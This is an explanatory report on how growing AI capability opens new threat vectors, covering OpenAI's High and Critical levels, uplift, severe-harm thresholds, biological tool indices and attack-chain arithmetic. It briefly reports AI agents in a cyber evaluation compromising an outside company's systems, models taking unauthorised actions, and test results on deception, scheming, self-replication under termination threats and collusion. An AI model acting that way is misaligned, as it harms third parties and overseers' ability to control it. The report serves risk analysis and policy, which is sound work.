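# How New Threat Vectors Emerge as AI Models Grow More Capable

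## What is a threat vector, and what makes one new?

In AI safety, a threat vector is a way a human or AI could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or many billions of dollars in damage. Companies that build large AI models look for threat vectors because the same ability can often be used for good or harm. A model that repairs software can also help an attacker find flaws in it, and a model that helps biology students with laboratory work might also help someone make a biological weapon.

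Most AI models are far from able to open a route of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the maker of ChatGPT tests for dangerous abilities. The company wrote there in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, the company placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest of its danger levels for cyberattack. Astra is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its date. OpenAI's finding does not apply to the translation tools, photo editors and small chatbots that most people use.

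### The parts of a threat vector

A child's attempt to get biscuits illustrates the parts of a threat vector. A four-year-old (the actor) wants biscuits before dinner (the aim). The biscuits are in a tin on a high shelf (the target). She has to find the tin, climb to the shelf and open the lid (the steps), and she needs a stool to climb (the means). If she succeeds, she spoils her dinner (the harm). Changing any one part makes it a different route. If the actor were her teenage brother, for example, he could reach the tin without a stool.

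A bottleneck is a step at which most would-be attackers fail, just as a high shelf stops most four-year-olds. Much of the argument about AI and weapons is about which bottlenecks a model can help someone get past.

A threat model sets out in advance who might cause harm, by what steps, with what help and with what result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build one in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help bring it about. Or they can start with what a model can do and ask where that could lead. The two approaches may well produce different lists of threats, and the Forum advises combining them.

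A threat model in this sense need not include numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a fuller version that traces the causal path from hazard to harm and estimates how likely the path is and how bad the result would be. Nuclear engineers have made such estimates since the 1970s by breaking a reactor accident down into smaller failures and assigning each a probability. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on how to do this for AI. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do in the way an engineer can list how a valve fails. The threat models behind today's safety rules are therefore mostly scenarios with expert judgement attached, even when a company's verdict on a model sounds exact.

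### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. A new stool gives a four-year-old almost no uplift in a kitchen full of chairs, because the child can climb on a chair instead. Any claim about uplift therefore depends on the baseline, meaning which other means the analyst counts as available.

For its lower biology threshold, OpenAI compares a beginner who has the model with a beginner who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A developer could instead ask how much its model adds to what is currently on the market. The Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-off for developers deciding how much risk to accept. A fixed standard is consistent, but it may hold back a careful developer while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving standard adapts as the market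 changes, but it is prone to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so nobody objects to any of them, and the small increases eventually add up to a dangerous capability.

OpenAI combines both approaches. It measures a beginner's gain against a 2021 baseline, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, says OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge any change publicly.

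A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator picks in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. The distance between a model's measured ability and the threshold is its safety margin. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these thresholds "tripwires". Google DeepMind (2025) calls them critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Karnofsky states the commitment as an if-then rule. If a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. Developers tie the rule to ability rather than to harm because some harms would happen too fast, or be too hard to undo, for anyone to respond afterwards.

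### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability it tracks. High means ability that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical means ability that could realistically open a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". If a model reaches High, the company must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, the company must have safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself is a danger on the company's own computers even before release.

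The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted their removal. The levels had little practical effect, since everyone had agreed that developers could release Medium models, but they let people compare models that were still below High. The two remaining levels don't distinguish a harmless chatbot from a model just short of High.

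The line between High and Critical is also less clear than it sounds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with tools like those available in 2021. A High-level risk therefore involves both an existing vector and a new outcome. This wording makes sense only if "existing" refers to the kind of harm (people have made chemical weapons before) and "new" refers to who can cause it and how cheaply. But if the actor is part of a vector, a beginner who can now do what only specialists could do before is also a new vector. Many new vectors will appear at High, well before anything reaches Critical.

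In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised that it "will evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was already under way because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that dates mostly from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November 2026, none of them a new framework, and no press report of one seems to have appeared by 1 December. This suggests, but does not prove, that the 2025 definitions are still in force.

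On 30 November, OpenAI published a different kind of proposal. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would set common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a threshold is defined without reference to an actor, target or particular harm, so it could catch a dangerous model whose route to harm nobody had thought of, but it could also delay a model that has no such route.

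### Four senses of "new"

An old harm can become possible for new actors. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of low-skilled people becoming able to build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could make. The harm and some of the defences against it are familiar, but more people could cause it. Karnofsky describes analysts who study historical catastrophes and ask how the risk would change if more actors had been capable of causing them. One of his six tripwires is a model that can guide someone without expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that would do catastrophic damage.

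An old harm can also grow or become cheaper to cause while the actors stay the same. Criminals and intelligence services already break into computers, and a model that finds exploitable flaws much faster lets them attack more targets. Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion is based purely on how many people change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent. A falling cost has no obvious point at which it turns an old threat into a new one, so someone has to choose a threshold.

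A threat can also be new because it involves harm that nobody could cause before on any budget. This is the most natural reading of OpenAI's "no ready precedent". One of the company's examples is a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, for which analysts have no comparable past case. Karnofsky mostly excludes such harms on purpose. He considers abilities that at least some humans have, and asks what would happen if people could copy an expert with such abilities and put the copies to work for many users. This guards against entirely speculative scenarios but may miss something truly unprecedented.

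The actor in a threat vector need not be a person. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal, and it can do damage that no human intended. In its post on Astra, OpenAI lists two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people who use the model, and a model that takes unauthorised actions "even in the absence of a malicious user". Agents running a cyber evaluation had recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. The aim in that case is odd, because the agents were supposed to be taking a test. Jackson and colleagues point out that the established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers and do not account for an AI system as a threat actor in its own right.

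A single model can be new in several of these ways. Human experts have long found unknown flaws in well-protected software and written code to exploit them. OpenAI claims that Astra, with the right tools and access, can do this across many such systems without a person guiding each step. For a human attacker who got hold of it, that would change the scale and cost of an attack. If Astra acted on its own, there would be no human attacker. Whether the harm would also be unprecedented depends on how large a difference in scale must be to count as a difference in kind.

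### How much harm counts as severe

Every definition so far uses the term "severe harm", but there is no agreement on where severe harm begins. Four thresholds show the range: OpenAI's; the one in SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of frontier models; the one in the UK government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for its definition of a catastrophic event; and Karnofsky's.

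| Yardstick | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register | more than 1,000 deaths | tens of billions of pounds |
| Karnofsky | no separate figure | over $10 billion if the likelihood is substantial, over $100 billion if it is merely nontrivial |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |

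On the numbers alone, a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage and kills nobody would meet only California's threshold. A chemical release that kills 200 people would also meet California's threshold, but not the British or OpenAI ones. A cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage would meet every threshold except OpenAI's, and an engineered pandemic that kills millions would meet them all. So a Californian regulator may have reason to worry about a model that could help bring down one large company's network, while OpenAI could find that the same model poses no risk of severe harm under its own definition.

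OpenAI explains in a footnote that it sets a high threshold for severe harm so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Karnofsky justifies a high threshold by arguing that, in principle, the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including any delay to the good uses of AI. Unlike OpenAI's definition of severe harm, his figures also take likelihood into account, so a smaller catastrophe qualifies if it is likely enough.

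The choice has already determined how one vector, persuasion, is treated. Karnofsky includes mass persuasion among his tripwires and accepts that some harms are hard to value in money but may damage society just as much. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved it to other policies, such as its limits on using its products for political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in the same commentary, found the argument unpersuasive. He pointed to the first version of the framework, whose Critical level for persuasion described content strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. His objection seems right, since an ability like that could plausibly cause harm as severe as OpenAI's definition requires, but it does not show that any model is close to having that ability.

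AI makes fraud, harassment and intimate deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) easier to commit, but these harms mostly fall below every threshold in the table. Harassment and deepfakes usually hurt one person at a time, and under these definitions separate cases don't add up to a single catastrophe, however many people are harmed. Fraud could in theory grow large enough, but Karnofsky expects early incidents to push banks into better detection, some of it using the same AI, before losses reach that size. OpenAI's wider safety work does cover harms below its threshold, but those harms don't trigger the framework's requirement to hold a model back until safeguards are ready.

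## Why are most AI models and tools unlikely to cause severe harm?

Most AI models would not meaningfully help an attacker cause severe harm, though many can help with lesser harms such as fraud. This claim excludes the most capable models at any given time, and it needs a date because stronger new models are released every month. A weak model stays about as weak as it was on release unless someone retrains it or connects it to better tools.

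There are three reasons to think most AI models and tools are unlikely to cause severe harm. Most models fall well short of the abilities needed to cause it. Much of what they offer is already available from textbooks, search engines and ordinary software. And for some of the worst harms, the hardest steps happen away from the computer, and an attacker needs practical skill, materials, money and the will to carry them out.

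### How many models there are

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the site grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025, about half of which had fewer than 200 downloads. The company's later analysis of January to August 2026, as summarised in baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), put the total at 2.96 million and the share with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads at 85.6%. New uploads alone can't explain such a large rise in the share, so the two shares were probably calculated differently. Either way, a great many public models have hardly any users.

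Many of these models are also variants of one another. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the technology analysis firm Constellation Research. Between 180 and 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. A derivative may be little more than a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware.

Nobody seems to have counted the public models near the frontier, but their share must be tiny. Even a thousand of them would make up about 0.03% of the collection. GPT-6 Astra and other closed models are not in the collection because their developers don't publish the parameters.

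### How far below the frontier they are

Tests can show that the other models are weak, which download counts can't do because they measure popularity. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, from small open ones to commercial systems by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GAIA, a test made up of multi-step tasks that require tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B scored 5%. On problems from an American programming olympiad, they scored 63% and 3%. A model that fails nearly all such tasks is unlikely to plan and carry out an attack on a well-defended network.

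Small models are becoming more capable, though. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, which is about the same size as Meta's small model, scored 57% on a mathematics competition, while Llama-3.1-405B, an earlier model about fifty times as large, scored 30%. This complicates any rule that identifies dangerous models by their size or the computing power used to train them.

The Shanghai researchers also tested the models for dangerous abilities and tendencies in seven areas, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Green means developers can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Red means development or release should stop. No model was in the red zone in July 2025. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas with 13 newer models.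 In the table, "reasoning models" are those that work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Area | Zones in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | no model crossed the yellow line | harder tests of autonomous attack, in 32 environments |
| Biology and chemistry | yellow not ruled out for most models | no update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | most models yellow | reasoning models much more persuasive than earlier generations |
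| Deception and scheming | most green, some reasoning models yellow | 1–5% of bad training data enough to cause wider dishonesty |
| AI research beyond human control | no model crossed the yellow line | agents still picked up unsafe shortcuts and tools |
| Self-replication | most green, some reasoning models yellow | new test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between models | no zone given | no update |

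The two columns can't be read as a trend, because none of the 13 models was among the original 18 and the tests had also changed. The 2025 report does describe an apparent trend, in which newly released models had gradually worse safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Two weaknesses kept the models out of the yellow zone in the cyber tests. Liu and colleagues report that the models quickly solve easy and medium hacking exercises but fail those that need long planning, and rarely recover after a mistake. A better model could overcome either weakness. Their update covers models available by 31 January 2026, seven months before OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack. In biology and chemistry, where the Shanghai researchers had been least sure, the ratings still date from July 2025.

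### The index of biological tools

Besides chatbots, AI systems include biological tools, which are trained on biological data for a specialised task, such as designing proteins. According to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, most of these tools present limited risks, but no one had published a risk assessment of them when he wrote.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have since surveyed AI-enabled biological tools. According to *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering and the prediction of how a pathogen will behave, and found 1,131 tools across them. They narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced, mapped where each could matter in the development of a biological weapon, and gave each a composite score. *AI-enabled Biological Tool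 Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues) lists the score's components as misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. The score therefore reflects how easily someone could obtain a working tool as well as what the tool can do.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. It rated another 15 "Amber" and advised case-by-case follow-up assessments for them. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

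So even among the most advanced tools, about half raised no pressing concern. The team rated 13 tools Red, or 23% of the 57 it scored. Those 13 are about 1% of all 1,131 tools, but the true share of Red tools may be higher because the team didn't score the rest. The 23% is a poor estimate for the field as a whole, because the team picked the 57 for being advanced. A Red rating is also a recommendation to act, not a demonstration that anyone could cause a catastrophe with the tool. Outsiders can't check the judgements because, as Manlangit and colleagues note, the index doesn't name the tools it covers.

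According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the International AI Safety Report, 61.5% of the Red tools, or 8 of 13, are fully open source. The commentary also reports that 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards.

The public is currently protected in part because these tools are hard to use. Halstead thought scientific novices were unlikely to succeed with them because they would need both biological knowledge and programming skill. He also expected that general-purpose AI could eventually remove this barrier by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. Zakaria gives the same warning about agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools for design, engineering and planning, especially when agents use them, and mostly sets aside tools for harmless classification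 or quality control. Rating a tool on its own may therefore understate the risk once a capable agent can operate it.

### What AI adds, and what it leaves to the attacker

An AI model can be able to help with a harmful task and still add little to the risk of harm. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. They considered chatbots that help with information and planning, and biological tools that help design something harmful, and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk at the time.

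For chatbots, much of their case rests on a handful of experiments about planning:

- A 2023 study gave chatbots to three groups of students without scientific training and concluded that such models could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. It had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how far the students would have got with a search engine.
- RAND randomly assigned 45 people to plan an attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher.
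- OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and also found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, without full details of the method.

These results are reassuring about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, but they are not conclusive, even for those models. An experiment with a few dozen participants can easily miss a modest effect. Most of the studies also used the same outside contractor, so they are less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and describe the methods as immature.

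They also argue that information is only an early step. To carry out a biological attack, someone has to form the intention, settle on an idea, turn it into biological data, make a living agent from the data, grow and test it, and release it successfully. Each of the later steps takes laboratory skill and equipment. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily pick it up from a text. The review cites an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even veterans of the Soviet weapons programme, who had state support, described making a new bacterial strain as very complicated.

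The absence of AI is not much protection by itself. Halstead pointed out that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI, and that the price of making genes to order fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. The risk can therefore be serious even if AI provides little uplift. As the physical steps get cheaper, the same chatbot advice may also become more useful.

The argument about physical steps is also much stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, where nearly every step takes place on a computer and an agent with the right tools can carry it out directly. Money is less of an obstacle too. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of emails that trick a specific person into handing over a password or sending money. A human criminal may need hours or days to research each victim, so the method pays only against valuable targets,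 but a model can do the research for a small fraction of the cost. Carlini thought that models not much better than those of March 2025 would be enough for such attacks on a large scale. Most of the resulting harm would fall below the thresholds for severe harm, but the example shows that models can weaken barriers outside the models themselves, in this case the cost of researching each victim.

### What has happened to the early verdicts

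In 2019, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model it had just created. Carlini, who researches the security of AI systems, represented Google and intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. By his account, GPT-2 harmed nobody, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless only because it was not capable enough to do damage, and the people who worried about later models of the same kind had the better argument.

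In his 2025 essay, he set aside the possibility that models might find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, because he thought it was too obviously bad to need discussion. He wrote about cheaper and less sophisticated attacks instead. Eighteen months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, whose definition includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. GPT-2 is still harmless, but it is no longer a useful guide to what language models can do.

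The 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues is now disputed. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Peppin and colleagues wanted experiments that follow the whole chain and compare people with and without AI. Examples of a model giving good guidance don't meet that standard, though they weaken the claim that models have nothing useful to add. Trials with novices in real laboratories bear more directly on the question.

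Developers have meanwhile changed the evidence they require before they act. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* reports that three of them added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. This is a more cautious test than the one in the 2024 review. When the evidence is thin, it can be true both that nobody has shown a significant uplift and that a developer can't rule one out.

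Biological tools have also improved. The review found that the 2024 tools performed poorly in unexpected ways and would probably improve slowly, because good biological data are scarce and expensive. Zakaria reports that researchers have since used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses don't infect people, and specialists did the work, so the result doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. But it is a reason not to assume that the weaknesses of the 2024 tools will last. Peppin and colleagues themselves called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warned against reading their findings as dismissing the risk.

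OpenAI's reassuring statement about its own models came in April 2025, four months after the review. The company wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. But it added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create meaningful risk, and would therefore need safeguards it could rely on. This warning came true for cyberattacks in less than seventeen months.

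### "Most" by number and "most" by use

If each model counts once, the claim that most models are unlikely to cause severe harm is very strong. It would remain true even if Hugging Face hosted several thousand dangerous models. If 99.9% of its 2.96 million models were harmless, 2,960 would still be dangerous, so a high percentage of harmless models is only limited reassurance.

The number of models capable of severe harm could also rise suddenly. Many models derive from a few families, so a dangerous ability in one popular open-weight model could spread to many of its descendants. Some would lose the ability when compressed or retrained, but others would keep it, and nobody could recall the copies.

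Use is concentrated in a small share of models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, compiled the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, which had 2.2 billion downloads. The average was about 2,600 per model, but a typical model gets only a small fraction of that. Hugging Face found that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Popular models aren't necessarily the most capable, however. A small model that sorts text or labels pictures may have millions of downloads and pose no severe risk.

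Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In late 2025, open models handled about a third of the text there and closed models roughly two-thirds. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere. Still, leading models' share of requests is far larger than their share of the total number of models. Measured by use, "most" AI is probably not as far from the frontier as the count of models implies.

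Neither measure directly shows how much danger there is. Nearly all requests to a leading model are harmless, so heavy use doesn't mean frequent misuse. An attacker cares about the most capable model within reach and whether its safeguards hold, and the millions of weaker models don't affect either.

### Why "no harm so far" is weak evidence

Peppin and colleagues knew of no case of anyone misusing a biological tool to cause real-world harm. The lack of known cases is useful but limited evidence about the risk, because severe harms are rare even when the risk is high.

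Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a new model may have tripled that chance to 3%. There would be no catastrophe in five years about 95% of the time if the model had made no difference, and about 86% of the time if it had tripled the risk. After five years without a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the model tripled the risk only from 50% to about 47%.

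The numbers are invented, and they overstate how much evidence the record provides, because they assume that the model stays the same for five years. In practice, developers replace their leading models within months. A record without severe harm is some evidence about what today's models can do, but much less about next year's, which will be more capable by an amount that is hard to predict.

Severe harm may also be absent for reasons other than models' limited ability. A would-be attacker may need months to learn what a new model can do and to gather materials, and an open-weight model remains available throughout. Safeguards may also have stopped attempts that would have succeeded without them. When OpenAI relied on its models' limitations, the lack of severe harm was at least some evidence that those limitations were real. Once a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out danger,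 a lack of harm may mean that the model is still too weak, that the safeguards work, or that nobody has yet made a serious attempt.

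## How does a gain in capability open a new threat vector?

A model can open a new route to harm without being able to carry out a whole attack. Most attacks take several steps, and an attacker who fails at one usually gets nothing from the others. If a model helps with the step the attacker couldn't do, the attacker's existing skills may be enough to complete the attack.

If the child who wants biscuits has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three steps (finding the tin, climbing up to it and opening the lid), she gets a biscuit one time in eight. A stool that makes the climb certain doubles her chance to one in four. If someone has glued the lid shut, the stool doesn't help.

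### An attack as a chain of steps

Suppose an attack has n steps and all of them must succeed. Its chance of success is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

where p1 is the chance of completing the first step, p2 the second, and so on. The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another.

Take an attack with five steps, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and a model that can raise that chance to 0.6.

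| What the model improves | Chance that the attack succeeds | Compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.00032 | 1 |
| one step | 0.00096 | 3 times |
| all five steps | 0.078 | 243 times |

Breadth of capability matters a great deal because gains at different steps of an attack multiply. A better password-guessing program improves one step of a cyberattack, while a general-purpose model that writes code, reads manuals and drafts emails may improve most of them at once. A moderate gain at each step can then turn a very unlikely attack into a fairly likely one.

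A step that the model can't help with limits the attack's overall chance of success. Suppose the attack has a sixth step, such as getting hold of a controlled material, which succeeds one time in 1,000 with or without AI. Even if the model made the other five steps certain, the attack would succeed only one time in 1,000. If each of those five steps has a 0.6 chance of success, the attack's chance is about one in 13,000, up from about one in 3 million. That is a 243-fold uplift, so the chance of harm can stay small even when the uplift is very large.

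The steps in a real attack chain are rarely equally hard. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a one in 1,000 chance at the fifth. The whole attack succeeds about 0.07% of the time. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise that rate by only a ninth, but a model that raised the chance at the hard step to 50% would raise it 500-fold, to about 33%. This would open a route that almost never worked before, and the gain behind it might be a single narrow skill that looks unremarkable in a test.

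### More attempts and more ways through

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm from each success. Multiplying the first two gives the total number of attempts in a year (N), so the expected number of successes in a year is N × P.

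If 1,000 people each try the five-step attack once, they can expect 0.32 successes without the model and about 78 with it. Even without the model, the chance of at least one success is about 27%, so an attack that rarely works is still a concern if enough people try it. A model can also increase the number of attempts, either by attracting people who would never have tried or by doing the work faster. OpenAI's High level for cyberattack covers this kind of increase. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

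Attackers often have several ways to complete a step. To get into a company's network, for example, they might trick an employee or exploit a flaw in a public website. The step fails only if every option fails. With five independent options that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The same arithmetic applies to five tries at one step. An agent that can retry with little effort and without being noticed may therefore be much more dangerous than you would expect from its success rate on a single try. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the agent loses most of that advantage.

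### Where independence fails

The steps of a real attack are seldom independent, most obviously because the attacker's skill affects all of them. Suppose half of all attackers have a 40% chance at each of the five steps and the other half have no chance at any. The average at each step is still 20%, but 0.5% of attacks now succeed, which is 16 times the figure from multiplying the five averages. Multiplying averages can badly understate the risk when a few capable attackers account for most of the successes.

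Analysts can deal with part of this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, as Murray and colleagues do. If the experts can estimate these conditional chances, multiplying them is correct even when the steps depend on one another. But N also depends on P, because more people will probably attempt an attack once it becomes likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this.

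AI adds another source of dependence, because the same model may be doing every step. The research organisation METR runs AI agents several times on each task in its test suite. If the runs on a task were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The real figure is 83%, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites. So an agent that has failed at a task is more likely to fail again than its average score suggests, and retries help less than the 67% above implies. An agent that has succeeded can probably repeat the success against the next similar target.

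In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that harms such as disinformation and wider access to weapons could also interact, doing more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. He aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate. If he is right, adding up separately calculated risks would underestimate the total.

### What the model gives for nine cyberattacks

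*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the chain model to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (deceptive emails) to espionage by a leading state. It estimates the risk without useful AI, with the best models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that can do every task in two cybersecurity tests.

The best models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model raised it further. In an attack on large infrastructure, such as a power plant, the bottleneck was sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The estimators judged that existing models couldn't give meaningful help with these, but that a model able to complete the tests probably could.

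The main contributor to the increase varied across the nine scenarios. In some it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the estimators expected other limits, such as a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest, to constrain attackers even if AI was cheap.

These figures are structured guesses. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity specialists, estimated the other eight, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. Where both groups estimated the same scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did. AI seemed to lower the risk in two scenarios, but this may partly reflect how the simulated experts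 stated their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Longer tasks

Newer models also succeed at longer tasks, which matters because serious attacks can take skilled people weeks. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed professionals on a suite of 170 mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

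p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, p is 0.5. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Two points on the curve are enough to find β. METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so the curve is fairly flat. The model often fails at hour-long tasks but succeeds at some very long ones. METR has since enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and revised the estimates, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains, so this report uses the original figures only to calculate the slope.

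Suppose a later model has the same slope and a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The table compares the two models on a task that would take a person 40 hours, on five such tasks that must all succeed, and on a single task of 200 hours.

| 50% horizon | One 40-hour task | Five separate 40-hour tasks | One 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 49 min | 0.22 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 16 h | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.19 |
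| Increase | 1.6 times | 12 times | 1.8 times |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it extends the curve well beyond the tasks that METR used to fit it, and because automatically scored software tasks are a poor match for an attack on people who are trying to stop it. But it shows how a modest gain on each task can become about a twelvefold gain on a chain of five.

The last two columns both cover 200 hours of work, but the earlier model has less than one chance in 1,000 of completing a chain of five 40-hour tasks and one chance in ten of completing a single long task. The figure for the chain, and therefore the twelvefold gain, assumes that success on each task is independent of success on the others. METR's curve describes a mixture of tasks, some of which are easy for the model from beginning to end however long they take a person. An attack made of very different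 steps may behave more like the chain, and an attack that repeats similar work may behave more like the single long task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that fits the chain exactly. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

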